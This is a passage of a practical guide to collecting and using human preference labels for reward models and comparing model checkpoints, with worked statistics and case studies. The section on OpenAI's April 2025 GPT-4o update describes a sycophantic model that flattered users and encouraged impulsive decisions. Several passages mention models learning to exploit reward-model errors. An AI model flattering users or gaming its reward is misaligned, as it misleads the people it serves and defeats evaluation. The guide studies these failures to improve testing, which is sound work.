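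Annotation teams can also look for suspicious labels among those to which a model assigns a low probability during training. In one example from *RE-PO* (2025), the task was to give only a category number from 1 to 14. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated the probability that the label was correct at about 0.04. A low estimate is a good reason for a person to recheck the label, but an expert who spots an error that other annotators miss will also produce improbable labels.

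Audits can catch faults that annotators overlook. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowd workers to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. On some comparisons, the website secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. Their reasons for the swapped answers were about as long as their reasons for answers they had actually chosen and took about as much time to write, so checking length or writing time would not have exposed the swaps.

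A scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by a language model. Wu recounts that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release.

When using timing data to find bad labels, a lead should also consider the length and difficulty of the answers instead of setting one minimum time for every comparison. Annotators for the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per comparison. Ten seconds may be plenty if one answer is in the wrong language, but it is not enough to read two 300-word answers that differ in a single fact.

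If annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer gets the chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it paid for. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the web but banned language models. Such a ban is hard to enforce. Suppose annotators used a chatbot to write 40 of 1,000 reasons for their choices, and a detector flags 90% of chatbot text and 5% of human text. It would flag 36 chatbot reasons and 48 human ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

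Repeated phrases, pasted text and a long paragraph that appears within seconds are better clues, but not proof. Translation tools can leave similar traces, which matters for projects like Community Alignment, where annotators in every country had to explain their choices in English. An in-house lead can simply ask the annotator to talk through the comparison, which someone who read both answers should be able to do.

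### One label on many items or several on fewer

A team with time for 3,000 labels could judge 3,000 comparisons once each. If each annotator is right 85% of the time, about 450 of the labels will be wrong. The team could instead judge 1,000 comparisons three times each and take the majority answer. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, which leaves about 60 wrong labels.

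The team needs a third label only when the first two annotators disagree, because otherwise it can't change the majority. At 85% accuracy, two annotators agree about 75% of the time, so each comparison needs an average of about 2.25 labels. The 3,000 labels then cover about 1,330 comparisons with the same accuracy. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) also predicted which repeats were unnecessary. On two image datasets, they removed over 35% of repeats and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

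Single labels still provide more information in total under an idealised calculation. If errors are random, the information in a label is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is its accuracy. That gives 1,470 units for the single labels (3,000 × 0.49) and 770 for the majority labels (1,000 × 0.77). Even the 1,330 comparisons contain only about 1,030 units. The calculation assumes that new comparisons cost nothing to prepare and that training doesn't memorise the wrong labels.

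Experiments have given mixed results, partly because those assumptions don't always hold:

- With a fixed budget of image labels, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) got the best results from one label per image. But this depended on the paper's own method for estimating workers' accuracy. With a standard method, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.
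- Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, studied poker hands and handwritten digits. The noisier the labels were, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones.
- *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. It was best to buy only weak labels with a budget of up to $64, only good ones above $1,024, and often a mixture in between.

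Research on preference data suggests that label quality matters a great deal, though it doesn't directly compare one label per item with three. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement. After the researchers checked and filtered the data, 290,000 comparisons were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that reward models learned more from clear, robust preferences than from ambiguous ones.

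A small team whose annotators are usually right can reasonably label most training comparisons once and have a second annotator label a random sample. Each gold item and test set item should get at least three labels, because one error there can distort many later decisions.

### How wrong labels affect the final model

Label errors can do considerable damage to a reward model without much effect on its accuracy, the figure developers usually watch. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the comparisons. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, and halved with about 16% of the labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

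Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. Yet even that reward model gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only the scores would have thought the picks were improving.

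The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because annotators are most likely to mislabel close pairs. But the original labels were far from clean, as participants in Wu's first experiment agreed with them only 56% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels was also the standard for judging the picks.

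Afsharrad and colleagues also found only a small drop in accuracy. When they made 25% of the labels random, their reward model's score on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can amplify the remaining errors, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a bad batch of labels did no harm.

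The best training method may also depend on how many labels are wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared the usual Bradley-Terry approach with a simpler classifier, using 40,000 labels of varying quality. The Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. The Dawid-Skene method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, instead estimates each annotator's error rates along with the correct labels, and it doesn't need gold items.

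Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 1,000 comparisons:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 470 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 110 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 210 |
| Cleo disagrees with the other two | 210 |

In its simplest form, with one error rate per person, the method works like this:

1. **Estimate the labels.** Start with the majority vote.
2. **Estimate the annotators' accuracy.** Ana matches the majority 89% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 79% each.
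3. **Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to accurate annotators.** When Ana chooses A and the others choose B, the weight for A is 0.89 / 0.11, or 8.1. The weight for B is (0.79 / 0.21)², or 14.2. The chance that A is correct is 8.1 / (8.1 + 14.2), or 36%.
4. **Repeat.** Recalculate everyone's accuracy, counting each of those comparisons as 36% of a success for Ana, then recalculate the labels, until the figures stop changing.

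The estimates settle at 95% for Ana and 70% each for Ben and Cleo. The chance that Ana is right when the other two outvote her is now 78%, so the method overturns the majority. Her estimate is higher because she agrees with each of them 68% of the time, while they agree with each other only 58% of the time. If the estimates are correct, the majority is right on 89% of the comparisons, so the team would do better to use Ana's labels alone.

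The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates instead of a single figure. Suppose Ben chooses A 95% of the time when A is better, but 40% of the time when B is better. His vote for A is weak evidence, since it is only 2.4 times as likely when A is better as when B is better (0.95 / 0.40). His vote for B is stronger evidence, since it is 12 times as likely when B is better as when A is better (0.60 / 0.05).

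Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the full method to preference labels, with ties as a third option. They then give comparisons more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. With the formula's adjustable setting at 0.5 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98, a 4–1 vote 0.75 and a 3–2 vote 0.53. They report better results than with standard training, which treats all three votes alike.

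The method shares some weaknesses with a majority vote. If a confident tone fools both Ben and Cleo, their agreement makes them look reliable and Ana look careless. An annotator with an unusual but consistent taste also gets a poor score. Huang and colleagues argue that the method doesn't unfairly penalise people who label ambiguous comparisons. But the method assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same for easy and hard items, so someone who is assigned the hardest comparisons could still look unreliable.

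Small teams often double-label too few comparisons to estimate each annotator's error rates reliably. If a team of five double-labels 200 comparisons a week, each member labels only 80 of them. A is the better answer in about 40 of those and B in about 40, so each error rate is measured on about 40 items. Even if the lead knew the correct answers, a measured error rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The margin is wider when the correct answers also have to be estimated.

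Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 400 shared comparisons per person. With three labels per comparison, the team would have to produce 2,000 labels, which is most of a week's work. Until then, a small team will learn more by settling a few dozen disagreements and counting how often each person was wrong.

### What to do with disputed labels

Once a team has checked for mistakes, it can discard the remaining disputed comparisons, settle them, or train on the split itself.

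NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are good examples of discarding. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five labels per comparison from a vendor's annotators. The scale ran from −3, meaning that the first answer was much better, to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers then filtered the labels in three steps:

- They kept the three labels closest to one another. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, they would keep −1, 2 and 3.
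- They dropped the comparison if those three still covered more than two points, as they do here. This removed 10% of comparisons.
- They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. If it was 0, as with −1, −1 and 1, they left the comparison out of training. This removed another 22%.

About 70% of the comparisons remained. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, partly as an automatic result of the filtering. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used almost the same rules, but they dropped a comparison if even one annotator marked both answers as invalid.

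Reward models trained on both datasets did very well on benchmarks. But neither paper isolates the effect of the filters, and the datasets were also built with detailed guidelines and careful recruitment, so it isn't clear how much the filters contributed.

A small team could easily copy the "neither answer is valid" option, but the other steps would leave it with far fewer usable comparisons. If it produced 2,500 labels a week with three to five per comparison, it would cover 500 to 830 comparisons and keep perhaps 350 to 580 after filtering. Removing outliers is also riskier with few annotators. If Ana is the only one who knows any medicine, the filter may often remove her labels on medical questions as outliers. The lead should therefore record whose labels the filter removes, and on which topics.

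Discarding comparisons also removes many of the cases a developer most needs to understand, and it leaves the reward model without examples of how to score them.

Adjudication keeps the disputed comparisons and gives each a final label. It works best when there is a fact to check or a rule to apply. The reviewer should judge the answers before reading the annotators' reasons, to avoid being swayed by a persuasive one. If 200 comparisons have two labels each and annotators agree on 75% of them, there are 50 disputes, which take ten hours to settle at 12 minutes each. When a dispute is purely a difference in taste, adjudication only adds one more opinion, which is then recorded as the correct answer.

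Developers can also train the reward model on the annotators' vote shares instead of the majority label. If three of four annotators prefer answer A, the model is trained to predict a 75% chance that A is preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. On a standard benchmark, reward models trained on vote shares were less accurate with one dataset (71.7% against 75.9%) and more accurate with another (79.4% against 77.7%). But reward models trained on majority labels tended to give less trustworthy probabilities. When the researchers used one of these for reinforcement learning, the language model soon learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

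Vote shares have a limitation of their own. An ordinary reward model can represent a split vote only by giving the two answers similar scores, so it can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds mediocre from two that people either love or hate. A variance-aware model gives each answer an average score, r, and a spread, s, which shows how much opinions of it vary. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of preferring A to B is:

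P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Comparisons alone can't determine these averages and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels, called anchors, which record whether an answer meets a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the low standard is a score of 0 and the high one a score of 1. If 84% of people think an answer meets the low standard and 16% think it meets the high one, its average is 0.5 and its spread is 0.5. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0.5, but the spread is 1. A cautious developer can then prefer the first answer. In the paper's tests, penalising a large spread led to better choices.

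With anchors, accuracy on the same benchmark rose to 78–82% for the first dataset and 80–84% for the second. However, the anchors came from a strong outside reward model or AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from the information those models added rather than from handling disagreement better. The experiments also used small models.

An in-house team could supply the anchors by rating each answer as poor, acceptable or good during the comparison. It may not need ratings for every comparison, since the models in the paper kept most of their advantage with only half of the anchor labels. Vote shares require several labels per comparison, and three votes give little information about any one pair. A 2–1 result is compatible with anywhere from about 21% to 94% of people preferring the winner. For a small team, extra votes will probably be most useful on questions of taste that its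 users often raise. A reviewer can settle disputes about facts.

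## Comparing model versions side by side

After training a new checkpoint on its annotators' labels, a developer still has to find out whether the checkpoint is better than the version users already have. The reward model's scores can't establish this, because the new checkpoint may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The annotators therefore compare answers from the two versions directly.

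### Setting up the test

Suppose the developer in the cactus example has trained checkpoint 9 on several weeks of labels about mistaken assumptions and wants to know whether it should replace checkpoint 8.

The team first decides what the comparison needs to show. If it wants to show an improvement, it might require the whole 95% interval for the win rate to lie above 50%. If it has fixed a known fault and only wants to check that nothing else got worse, it might accept an interval that lies above 47%. It should write down the pass mark and the number of prompts before anyone sees a result. A team that checks the results after 100, 200, 300 and 400 prompts, and stops as soon as one version is significantly ahead, has about a 13% chance of declaring a winner between two equally good versions, instead of the intended 5%.

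The next step is to choose prompts that reflect what people will use the model for, in roughly the right proportions, and that don't resemble the training data. The engineers then run both versions on every prompt with the same hidden instructions, length limit, tools and temperature, and keep the first answer from each. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make the results less noisy, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make scores vary more from question to question.

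As with preference labels, the software hides which version wrote each answer and shuffles the order. This is harder to keep hidden from an in-house team, whose members may have read hundreds of answers from one checkpoint and recognize its style. The team can check for this by asking annotators to guess which answer came from the newer version in pairs they rated as ties. If they are usually right, they are identifying the versions by style.

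Finally, each annotator picks the better answer or calls a tie, and gives a short reason. If the new version loses, these reasons help the team understand why.

### Reading the result

On 400 prompts, checkpoint 9 wins 190 comparisons, ties 50 and loses 160. Its win rate is (190 + 25) / 400, or 53.75%.

To find the margin of error, the team scores each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.466. Dividing it by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 49% to 58%, so the team can't tell which version is better. But checkpoint 9 is unlikely to be more than about a point worse, so a team that had chosen 47% as the lowest acceptable score could release it.

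The interval depends on the number of ties as well as the win rate. With 115 wins, 200 ties and 85 losses, the win rate would again be 53.75%, but the interval would run from 50.3% to 57.2%, just enough to show an improvement. A team should therefore report all three counts.

The overall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | 95% interval |
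|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has a mistaken assumption | 56 | 8 | 16 | 75% | 66–84% |
| Other everyday advice | 48 | 16 | 56 | 47% | 38–55% |
| Writing | 42 | 14 | 44 | 49% | 40–58% |
| Programming | 44 | 12 | 44 | 50% | 41–59% |

Checkpoint 9 is clearly better at the task its developer trained it for but shows no sign of improvement elsewhere. The result in the first row is convincing partly because the team had planned that comparison in advance. If the team had instead sorted the prompts into twenty categories afterwards, it would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two identical versions.

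A fifth of these prompts contain mistaken assumptions. If only a twentieth of real requests do, the team should give that row less weight, which lowers the overall win rate to 49.8%. The team can reasonably include extra prompts on the fault it is fixing, but it has to correct for them before claiming that users will prefer the new version.

The team then reads the losses. Suppose the annotators complained about unnecessary warnings in 31 of the 56 losses on everyday advice. The engineers then have a specific problem to fix, which they could not have learned from the win rate. Reading the losses also shows how serious they are. A win rate counts a slightly stiff tone the same as a dangerous dose of medicine, but a single answer with a dangerous dose may be reason enough to hold back a version that wins overall.

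### How many judgments are enough

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for planning such a test. It counts only decisive judgments, meaning those that aren't ties. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, written as a fraction, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about:

n = 1.96 / δ²

For a 90% chance, 2.63 replaces 1.96. Halving the difference quadruples the number of judgments needed. The table assumes that one comparison in eight is a tie, as in the example, and that each comparison takes 3 minutes.

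| True win rate without ties | Decisive judgments, 80% chance | Decisive judgments, 90% chance | Prompts for 80% | Hours for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 195 | 260 | 220 | 11 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | 890 | 45 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 | 5,600 | 280 |

A team of five that labels for 125 hours a week could detect a 55% win rate in two days. Detecting a 52% win rate would take more than two weeks, by which time the engineers may have a newer checkpoint. The example test had only 350 decisive judgments, so even if checkpoint 9's true win rate were 55%, the test would have missed it slightly more than half the time.

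An inconclusive result is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six of them, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%, with a typical gap of 7 points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 500 judgments. Most of the other gaps were much larger, but Chatbot Arena compares models from different companies, and successive checkpoints of one model are probably closer together.

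Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and using the result to plan the full test. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a test of about 730 judgments. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the number actually needed could be under 100 or many thousands. A pilot that small can help spot a very large difference, estimate the share of ties and find confusing instructions. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would be worthwhile.

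A narrower set of prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. Lee compared Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about one and a half times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, a model that clearly wins on a narrow set of tasks may not win on the prompts users write.

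A team can also use a method that lets it check the results as often as it likes. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) treats the judgments as a series of bets. In a simple version, checkpoint 9 has an evidence score that starts at 1. Each win multiplies the score by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9, values that suit a true win rate of around 55%. If checkpoint 9 is no better than checkpoint 8, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the test runs. Checkpoint 8 has its own score, calculated the same way, and the test stops when either score reaches 20. Raising the limit to 40 keeps the chance of wrongly naming a winner to at most 5% even if the versions are exactly equal.

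In the example, 190 wins and 160 losses leave the evidence for checkpoint 9 at 3.5, well short of either limit. With a true win rate of 55% and a limit of 40, the test would stop after about 740 decisive judgments on average, only slightly fewer than the 780 in a fixed test. Some tests would finish much sooner and others much later. The reduction is larger when one version is far better or worse than expected, because the team can then stop within a day.

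### Why three judgments on one prompt are worth less than three prompts

If the team collects three judgments on each of its 400 prompts, the resulting 1,200 judgments contain less information than one judgment on each of 1,200 different prompts would.

A win rate is uncertain for two main reasons. The team might have chosen prompts that happen to suit one version, and the annotator might have chosen differently on another day. More judgments on the same prompt reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Miller works through the arithmetic for repeated answers to a test question, and it applies equally to repeated judgments. If the chance of a win varies evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, a third of the variance comes from the choice of prompts and two thirds from the individual judgments. With K judgments per prompt, the variance relative to a single judgment is:

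(1 + 2/K) / 3

Three judgments per prompt cut the variance to 56%, while three times as many prompts would cut it to 33%. Three judgments on one prompt are therefore worth about as much as single judgments on 1.8 prompts, and even unlimited judgments on one prompt would be worth no more than single judgments on three. The gain is even smaller if annotators judge the same two answers each time instead of freshly generated ones, because those answers may have been unusually good or bad.

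Treating the 1,200 judgments as independent would also make the result look too certain. In the example, the margin of error would appear to be 2.6 points instead of about 3.4. Miller found larger discrepancies in tests of Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On a maths test that used the same questions in several languages, it was almost twice as large. A team that translates 100 prompts into eight languages should not count them as 800 independent prompts.

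*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how to spend a fixed number of labels, though its aim was to predict how a panel would vote rather than to compare models. In all 15 simulated budgets, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer.

Other kinds of evaluation need more ratings per item rather than more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated tests of models that rate how offensive or toxic a text is. They found that 5 to 10 human ratings per text were often too few, and that collecting up to 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget than adding texts. The models had to match the average human rating of each text, which a few ratings estimate poorly. A side-by-side test needs only the average over all prompts, so errors on individual prompts largely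 cancel out.

Errors that come from an annotator's lasting preferences don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose the five annotators each judge 80 prompts, and people like them typically differ by 6 points in how often they prefer checkpoint 9. If the team wants to know what such people prefer in general, its margin of error grows from 4.6 points to about 7. Adding prompts would reduce the original 4.6 points, but the team would need more annotators to reduce the rest. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly found that analyses that tracked each annotator's habits across items needed larger budgets to reach a significant result. If the five annotators are applying a written policy, their personal differences should be addressed through training, and the 4.6-point margin fairly describes how this team judged.

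### Ranking several versions

Engineers often have more than two versions to compare. Testing every pair soon becomes expensive, since ten versions form 45 pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers use to score answers when they train a reward model, can also score the versions.

Suppose version A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.405, so A should be 0.81 ahead of C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if annotators have never compared the two.

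If annotators do compare A and C and A wins only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%. The difference between 63% and the observed 60% could easily be chance in a small test. A large difference that persists would suggest that the versions have different strengths, which a single ranking would hide.

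The team can use a method called a bootstrap to see how certain a ranking is. It draws a new sample of prompts at random from its own set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. It can repeat this a thousand times and count how often each version comes first.

The order of the versions usually becomes clear before the size of the gaps between them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) ranked text-to-speech systems for Indian languages. About 200 raters were enough to nearly reproduce the full study's order for five systems, and about 100 were enough for seven. Small gaps between neighbouring systems were still uncertain, which is a problem for a developer choosing between its two best candidates.

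Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the work by using a sorting algorithm, which doesn't need to compare every pair of versions. For each pair it does compare, a language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference. The method samples those prompts more often, then reweights the results to avoid favouring either version. They obtained accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Prompt selection helps only if some prompts separate the versions much better than others. Lee shows that when the difference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of allocating the judgments can help much. Two neighbouring checkpoints may well differ in this way, unless the engineers have changed something specific.

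### Whether other annotators would choose the same winner

A narrow interval shows only that similar annotators would probably give a similar result. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) asked what happens when a different kind of person judges.

Most of the evidence comes from MultiPref, whose 10,461 comparisons cover answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank*, the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and there were 227 crowd workers and experts in total.

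Experts disagreed with each other on the label for 50.1% of comparisons. To avoid settling split votes, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These comparisons were probably easier than average, so the true rate of opposite winners may be higher. Across the whole dataset, that rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

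Disagreement was about as common when one model was much better than the other as when the two were closely matched.

Yet experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in human judgments on MT-Bench. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, but the two groups ranked six models identically. Opposite verdicts can cancel out in a model's total, because the experts favour it on some prompts and the crowd workers favour it on others.

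In MultiPref, changing from experts to crowd workers moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them varies more, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart therefore have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Both groups ranked the models in the same order, but Jha estimates that at least one model would change position in 28% of repeated tests, so this result was the most likely one but far from certain.

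The gaps shrink when more models fall in the same range of win rates. Six evenly spaced models would be 4.0 points apart, and ten would be 2.2. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one change in the order rises to 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are normally distributed and independent for each model, and there were only six models to check those assumptions against. The estimates are best treated as a general warning about close rankings.

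The identical rankings also depended partly on the rule for handling split votes. Four of the five rules gave the same order for both pools, but the fifth, which Jha had not used in the main ranking, moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to annotators choosing answer B far more often than answer A.

For an in-house team, the choice of annotators matters more when two checkpoints score close together. Other annotators would very probably agree that a checkpoint 10 points ahead is better, but if the lead is only 1 point, the choice of annotators could easily decide the winner, and a larger test with the same team would not reveal the problem. In that case, the developer could have a second group judge some of the same prompts. A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the individual labels are reliable enough for training, since a reward model learns from each one.

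### How Cohere tested Command A

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its enterprise model of the same name, gives one of the more detailed public accounts of a developer's own side-by-side tests. Cohere had considered relying on public voting like Chatbot Arena's, but a new model often needs thousands of votes for a reliable score, and visitors tend to ask about simpler topics.

Cohere had its annotators write most of the test prompts from scratch, so that competing models would not already have trained on them. The annotators aimed for realistic tasks with several requirements, counting a request for a summary as one and a limit on its length as another. An earlier Cohere model helped filter out prompts that were too simple, which left about 800: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code.

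For each prompt, an annotator saw two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults, then stated a preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Cohere counted strong and slight preferences alike when calculating win rates. Using the full scale didn't change the ranking of the models, but it made annotators more confident in their choices.

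On average, 65 people worked on each run of 800 prompts, or about 12 prompts each, so no one person's taste could affect the result much. Cohere describes these annotators as specially trained and thanks its "internal annotators" in the acknowledgements. It also used outside annotators for other work and doesn't say how many of the 65 were in-house.

Command A was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, winning 50.4% on general prompts, 51.4% on reasoning and 46.8% on code. It beat Meta's Llama 3.3 70B clearly, with 63% to 72%, and lost to GPT-4.5 Preview on reasoning, with 30.7%. All these models are now old, but the test also shows how a developer can compare its own checkpoints. Cohere had built Command A by merging several specialist models, then "polishing" the result with further training on style and human preferences. It tested the checkpoints from before and after polishing against GPT-4o:

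| Prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% | 7.2 |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% | 10.0 |
| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% | 16.8 |

Cohere gives no margins of error for these figures. If about one comparison in eight was a tie and we treat the two tests as independent, the margins on the gains are about 6.9, 10.5 and 7.1 points. The gain on code is then clear, while the other two are borderline. Over all 800 prompts, the win rate rose from about 38% to 49%, well beyond the margin of error. Comparing the checkpoints' results prompt by prompt would probably narrow the margins, because both were tested against the same opponent on the same prompts.

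A common opponent is convenient because each new checkpoint needs only one test, which also shows how it compares with a competitor. But comparing the two checkpoints directly would have measured the gain more precisely, because the result would have sampling error from only one set of judgments.

Cohere's annotators also helped make its training data, so they may prefer Command A's answers because those answers follow habits the annotators taught it. They particularly liked the model's ability to keep to a requested format or style, which could be a real strength, a preference specific to Cohere's annotators, or both. OpenAI addressed this problem for InstructGPT by adding a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data. Cohere does not report a similar check.

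### OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed its review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

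Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and A/B tests. In an A/B test, a small share of users receive the new version, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced model designers also talked to each new version at length, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Like an in-house team, the designers knew the intended behaviour well and could report directly to the people in charge, though they were not ordinary annotators.

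The automated tests looked good. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return each day, according to four employees. Some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

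OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

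OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment.

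### How much weight a few experts deserve

OpenAI's account isn't enough to show that developers should always trust their testers. It doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 7 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update they object to would have a 28% chance of being seriously faulty. That is a good reason to delay a release for a few days and investigate, but not to abandon every update they object to.

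Good results elsewhere should lower that 28% only if a faulty update would usually have done worse. OpenAI's automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, and users may enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update could do at least as well as a sound one. The good results were therefore little reason to dismiss the objection. Adding more users to the A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, not whether its behaviour was good for them.

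Large tests deserve more weight than a tester's impressions when they measure the quality in dispute. If a tester feels that a new version writes worse code, but it passes more of a large and varied set of programming tests, the tester has probably seen a few unlucky examples. A difference of a few percentage points is also too small to judge reliably from a handful of conversations. Experts are most useful for noticing things that nobody thought to measure.

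Testers' impressions are more informative when they try both versions without knowing which is new. If five testers each guessed independently which version feels off, the chance that all five would pick the same one is 1 in 16. Testers should also save the exchanges that bothered them, since a colleague may be able to name a fault that a tester can only sense.

Annotators can then test for the suspected fault. For sycophancy, the lead could collect 200 prompts that invite flattery, such as a weak business plan from a user who is about to quit their job, and have annotators mark whether each version's answer praises the user more than the facts justify. Suppose they mark 20 of the old version's answers (10%) and 50 of the new version's (25%). The margin of error on that 15-point increase is about 7 points, so the tester was right. If each pair takes 3 minutes, five annotators can finish in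 two hours.

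## Sharing the work with AI judges

An AI judge could compare those 200 pairs of answers in minutes. Jha tested three AI judges on a single workstation, and each took between 49 and 122 minutes to label 2,500 comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order. A team of five people needs about a week to label 2,500 comparisons once.

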